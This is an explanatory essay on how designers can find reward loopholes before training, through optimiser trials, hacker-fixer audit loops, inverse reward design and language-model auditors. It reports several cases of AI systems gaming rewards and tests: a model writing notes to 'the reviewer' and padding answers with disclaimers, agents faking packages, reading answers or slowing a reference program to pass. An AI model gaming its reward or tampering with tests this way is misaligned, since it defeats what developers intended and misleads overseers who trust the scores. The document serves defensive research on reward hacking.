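Human reviewers have to imagine what an agent would do, but an optimiser can find strategies by trying actions and repeating those that score. The agent in the boat race found the lagoon this way, and OpenAI's researchers learned of the strategy by watching. A specifier can do the same deliberately by running an optimiser on a draft objective and watching what it does.

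### Training against a draft

The procedure is easy to describe:

1. Train an agent, or run a search, against the draft objective somewhere it can do no damage, such as a simulator or a computer cut off from the internet.
2. Look at the behaviour that scored highest.
3. If it defeats the purpose, change the objective or the environment.
4. Train again from a point before the bad behaviour appeared.

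Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed.

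This could work without anyone predicting the disclaimers, but someone still had to recognise them as a problem, and people can fail to do that. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use for longer than they should have.

A trial also reveals a strategy only if the agent finds it before the trial ends. The open models that learned exploits slowly in EleutherAI's experiments were from the Qwen family. Fine-tuning tests suggested that models from another family, GPT-OSS, generalise exploiting from one coding problem to others much more readily. An objective that looks safe in a trial with one model could therefore still fail with another.

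In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how long reward hacking takes to become dominant. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems that contained one of two known loopholes, and found the first step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach that point sooner. Letting a model make more attempts at each problem made it reach that point in fewer steps.

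They then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict eight training plans for a model nearly seven times larger. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan. A specifier could use such predictions to decide how long a trial needs to last. But the simulator learns from runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacks, so it can't predict when a strategy that nobody has described will appear.

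### Keeping more than the best strategy

Training usually settles on one strategy, so several others may go unnoticed. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems and used other language models to judge its answers. The judges accepted some worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and the researchers tracked 14 such patterns.

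Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, nearly always through a single pattern. Ten other patterns initially seemed strong enough to take hold, but nine of them lost to a stronger pattern in the same run. In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to block one pattern, and the model exploited a different one each time. Someone who watched only one run would therefore have seen only one of several loopholes.

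Quality-diversity search is designed to avoid this. It sorts strategies into categories and keeps the highest scorer in each, even if a strategy in another category scores far higher. For the robot vacuum cleaner, the categories could be based on where the dust comes from.

| Source of the dust | Best strategy found | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Jam the scale | 900 |
| The robot's own bin | Tip out the dust and collect it again | 400 |
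| The carpet | Scrape off fibres | 150 |
| The floor | Clean the house | 60 |

An ordinary optimiser would return only the first row. The designers would protect the scale, train again, and discover the strategy in the second row. With the whole table, they could see that three strategies score higher than cleaning the house and that rewarding a clean floor might prevent all three.

Someone still has to choose the categories. If the search sorted strategies by which room the robot was in, it might return the same strategy, jamming a scale, for the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom.

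#### Blocking each exploit and searching again

Recent audits of AI tasks instead find varied strategies through repetition. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task, a fixer changes the tests to stop it, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. The cycle repeats up to ten times. The method patches one strategy at a time, but it does so before training, when adding another patch takes little work.

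The solver matters because a fixer can make the tests too strict. When researchers saved money in one experiment by checking each repair against a single reference solution, the fixer blocked a legitimate programming tool along with the exploits.

Many of the tasks had several loopholes. In one task, an agent had to set up a virtual display but could pass by faking the software packages, the running program or the tool that reported the result. Fixing any one of these loopholes left the other two open.

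More attempts don't guarantee more variety. Another task scored a program by how much faster it ran than a reference program, so a hacker could score well by slowing the reference down. None of the 49 attempts by hackers that couldn't read the scoring code found this trick. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, so these hackers may have been able to find it, but only rarely. Hackers that could read the code found it twice, presumably because the code made it easier to notice that the score was a ratio of the two programs' speeds.

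Even the number of faulty tasks is uncertain. Zhong and colleagues found that 13 of the 89 tasks in a popular benchmark were hackable, while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports 47. Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks, so the gap may come from how they counted tasks rather than from a more thorough search.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

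Designers can also build a system that doesn't take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't account for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives through it.

Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, but only in the settings the engineer had in mind. Like Ratner and colleagues' later program, it assumes that the reward works well in those settings, and then reasons backwards:

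chance that w is the true reward ∝ chance of writing this reward if w were true × prior chance of w

An engineer who hates lava and one who loves it could sensibly write the same reward for a world with only dirt and grass. If the two attitudes were equally likely before we saw the reward, they are still equally likely afterwards.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes eight. The table shows each route's total reward if each lava square adds −10, 0 or +10.

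| True value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | 2 |
| 0, as the written reward implies | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 26 | 2 |

If the three values are equally likely, the direct route is worth 6 on average, so uncertainty alone does not stop the robot from driving through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if nobody had mentioned gold.

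In their simulations, the cautious robot avoided lava much better than the literal one, although both did worse when they first had to classify the terrain from sensor readings. The researchers supplied the rewards themselves and tested no human designers. They also assumed that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern, whereas people share biases about what comes to mind.

A more basic limit of inverse reward design is that it assumes the written reward works in the setting it was written for. In the boat race, the boat went round in circles in the same game that OpenAI's researchers had in mind. A program using inverse reward design would have taken the circling as evidence that the researchers wanted it. The method can protect against something new in the environment, such as lava, but not against a pathological solution that was available from the start.

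### Showing designers where plausible rewards disagree

In a study by Booth and colleagues, participant P25 wrote a reward that failed when food was far from the water. If P25 had only nearby food in mind, inverse reward design would leave open what the agent should do on longer trips, and a program could then show P25 a question about those trips.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that chooses new settings in which to test a designer's reward. The designer writes a reward that works in one setting, and the program infers a range of true rewards that would explain it. It then compares possible new settings and picks the one where the designer's revision should narrow the range most, usually one where the plausible rewards recommend different behaviour. The designer sees what the current reward does there and revises it.

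He and Dragan tested the program with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts wrote rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes around two other cars and two traffic cones. They worked through four rounds with each of three methods for choosing the next road layout: the program, a random draw, and a rule that put the most crowded roads first. On new layouts, rewards developed with the program produced the fewest violations (such as collisions and driving off the road) on average.

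Some of the layouts the program chose did not look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a road that had only two other vehicles on it. Some of the layouts that experts rated most highly as edge cases led to near misses that broke none of the researchers' seven rules, so a search for rule violations would not have found them.

With this approach, people have to recognise problems instead of imagining them, which they generally find easier. But He and Dragan did not ask the experts to list awkward situations themselves, so the study can't show that the program improves on an expert's own ideas. The program also chose only among arrangements of two cars and two cones, so it could not propose situations involving anything missing from the simulator, such as a pedestrian.

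### What a stronger agent might find

Results from one agent may be a poor guide to how a more capable one will behave. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, Covid policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, training agents with networks of different sizes on each reward. With five of the rewards, agents could score well while doing badly on the true aim, and in four of those cases this behaviour appeared abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

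One reward used the average speed of all cars as a substitute for short journey times. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the other cars did not have to slow down. For example, with ten cars already on the motorway, if an eleventh merges, all of them travel at 50 miles an hour. If it stops on the slip road, it never arrives, but the other ten travel at 60 and the average rises to 54.5.

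A specifier who tested only smaller networks would have seen sensible merging and a rising score. However, four of the nine rewards caused no such drop at any size tested.

These were small networks by current standards, and recent work suggests that the kind of training matters as well as size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models on identical tasks and finds that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had been through reinforcement learning, hacked at a substantially higher rate than DeepSeek-V3. A model's good behaviour before reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

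Results are more encouraging when a weaker model has more information. Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer, and let the hacker read the tests. They then attacked the repaired tests with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which couldn't read them. In some attacks the stronger model worked alone, and in others they gave it an exploit from a published report.

| Tasks | Attack | Success before repairs | Success after repairs |
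|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Stronger model's own ideas | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Stronger model's own ideas | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench | Published exploits | 50% | 39% |

The KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics chips and share one set of tests, so the zeros show that the loop secured a single scoring system. The repairs helped much less on the 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which are more varied. Knowing how the score works can make up for some lack of ability, but a specifier can't count on it to make up for all of it.

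### Asking language models for loopholes

Language models can search for loopholes by reading an objective and its code, without a training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that examined training environments in advance. The developers gave it examples of exploits from early experiments. It checked for those and found many others that the developers had not seen in training and their existing safeguards did not cover. The developers repaired the environments and ran the agent again until it found no more successful exploits in any of them.

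This is good evidence that a model can add to a team's list of exploits, though the developers reported the result themselves and did not say how many new exploits the model found. They kept checking for hacks during training because they expected the model to find shortcuts that the search had missed.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar auditor, BenchJack. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. After one round of repairs, almost all the original exploits failed. But in a second audit by BenchJack, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks.

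BenchJack works from a list of eight kinds of flaw, which the researchers compiled from past incidents. The 219 flaws all belong to those eight kinds, but that isn't evidence that no other kinds exist, since the auditor used the list to decide where to look.

Most of the flaws these audits find are also more like security holes than like the flaw that kept the boat in the lagoon. An agent passes because it can read the answers or alter the tests. The vacuum cleaner can game its objective by tipping out its bin even if nobody can tamper with the scale, and the rewards for goblins involved no tampering. Models have read a great deal about insecure software, so their success at finding security holes may not carry over to finding objectives that measure the wrong thing.

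People who specify objectives should ask language models directly for exploits. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) found that models which wrote cooperative strategies for a game also discovered ways to cheat when prompted to. The paper reports that one of these cheats gave the whole group better efficiency and sustainability scores than any of the honest strategies the models had written, so anyone relying on those scores to detect cheating would have seen an improvement.

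#### Do the predictions come true?

A long list of loopholes is more useful if specifiers can tell which ones training will find. Lyu and colleagues tested a simple rule for this. Each training step used 256 answers, so for each pattern they calculated:

expected rewarded answers per step = 256 × chance that the model produces the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

A pattern that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 69% of the time should earn about 3.5 rewards per step. A pattern that the model produces only 0.5% of the time should earn about 1.1, even though the judge accepts it more often, 86% of the time. The rule therefore predicts that training will exploit the first pattern first.

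In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest product of the judge's acceptance rate and the model's own tendency to produce it. The acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in six runs, and the model's tendency alone did so in two. The product was less useful later in training, because in some runs a second pattern replaced the first.

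The formula closely resembles Bear and colleagues' account of what comes to mind for people, which multiplies an option's frequency by its goodness. For a trained system, though, the second factor is what the judge rewards rather than what a person approves of. Specifiers are therefore unlikely to think of a strategy that they dislike but the judge accepts, even though a system that sometimes produces that strategy can easily learn to use it.

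The unmodified model produced one of the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, and runs that started from models without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore had to add the patterns to the model's earlier training data. Because they took the patterns from previous papers, they tested whether a list of known loopholes can be ranked, not whether a language model can write such a list.

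No study described here had a language model list an objective's loopholes before training and then scored the list against what the trained system did. The audits show that loopholes exist, but not that training would use them or that it would matter much. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison on simple programming problems in which training with leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points.

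#### Similar ideas

Asking several models, or one model many times, may produce the same few ideas. Work on design fixation raises this concern about models' ideas in general. The developer of curl found that people using AI tools sent in many detailed duplicate reports.

The Terminal Bench results fit the same pattern. Repairs based on one Gemini model's exploits cut the success rate of attacks that another Gemini model devised itself by more than half, from 39% to 17%. They cut the success rate of published exploits, which came from people and a variety of models, by only about a fifth. Perhaps the two Gemini models produce similar attacks, and the loop never found many of the attacks that others had devised. But a published exploit also gives the attacker a head start, which could explain some of the difference. None of these studies measured how many distinct kinds of failure different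 models list for the same objective.

#### Judging the list

If a model produces 200 possible loopholes, someone has to decide which to take seriously. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so 60% is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

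Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the same 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. That sample is tiny, but choosing among loopholes in one objective is more like comparing proposals that answer the same question.

Researchers found the judgments hard too. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals, and the benchmark kept only pairs with strong confidence and a clear gap in scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had about ten minutes per proposal and objected that the models also had too little time to think.

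Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems and measured how efficiently they used experiments to make progress. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the results of the best expert attempts with less than half as much computing.

This suggests that a specifier should have a model carry out each possible loophole in a simulator and record the score, rather than ask it which loopholes sound plausible, since a strategy that sounds absurd may score highly. Deciding whether a high-scoring strategy defeats the purpose still takes judgement. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to make this judgement, and found no false alarms when they checked 49 of the tasks by hand. They did not report a similar check for hacks that the model had mistaken for legitimate solutions.

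#### Cost and coverage

None of these studies allows a direct comparison with people listing possible failures. The best model in *TasteVal* cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts, but it was running experiments, not listing failures. Wang and colleagues offer both an automated auditor and a 30-question checklist for people, and point out that a person has to work through the checklist again for every new or revised benchmark. They did not measure how many of the 219 flaws a person using the checklist would have found.

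Researchers at least know how much work a machine search takes. Zhong and colleagues ran their loop on 100 KernelBench tasks for about a day. Lyu and colleagues estimated how a model tends to behave from 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number in one training run, but they also had to test the judge.

Researchers could make the missing comparison between human reviewers and a language model by giving each an hour to list the unintended strategies that the same draft objective might reward. They could then train agents on that objective and score both lists against the strategies the agents find.
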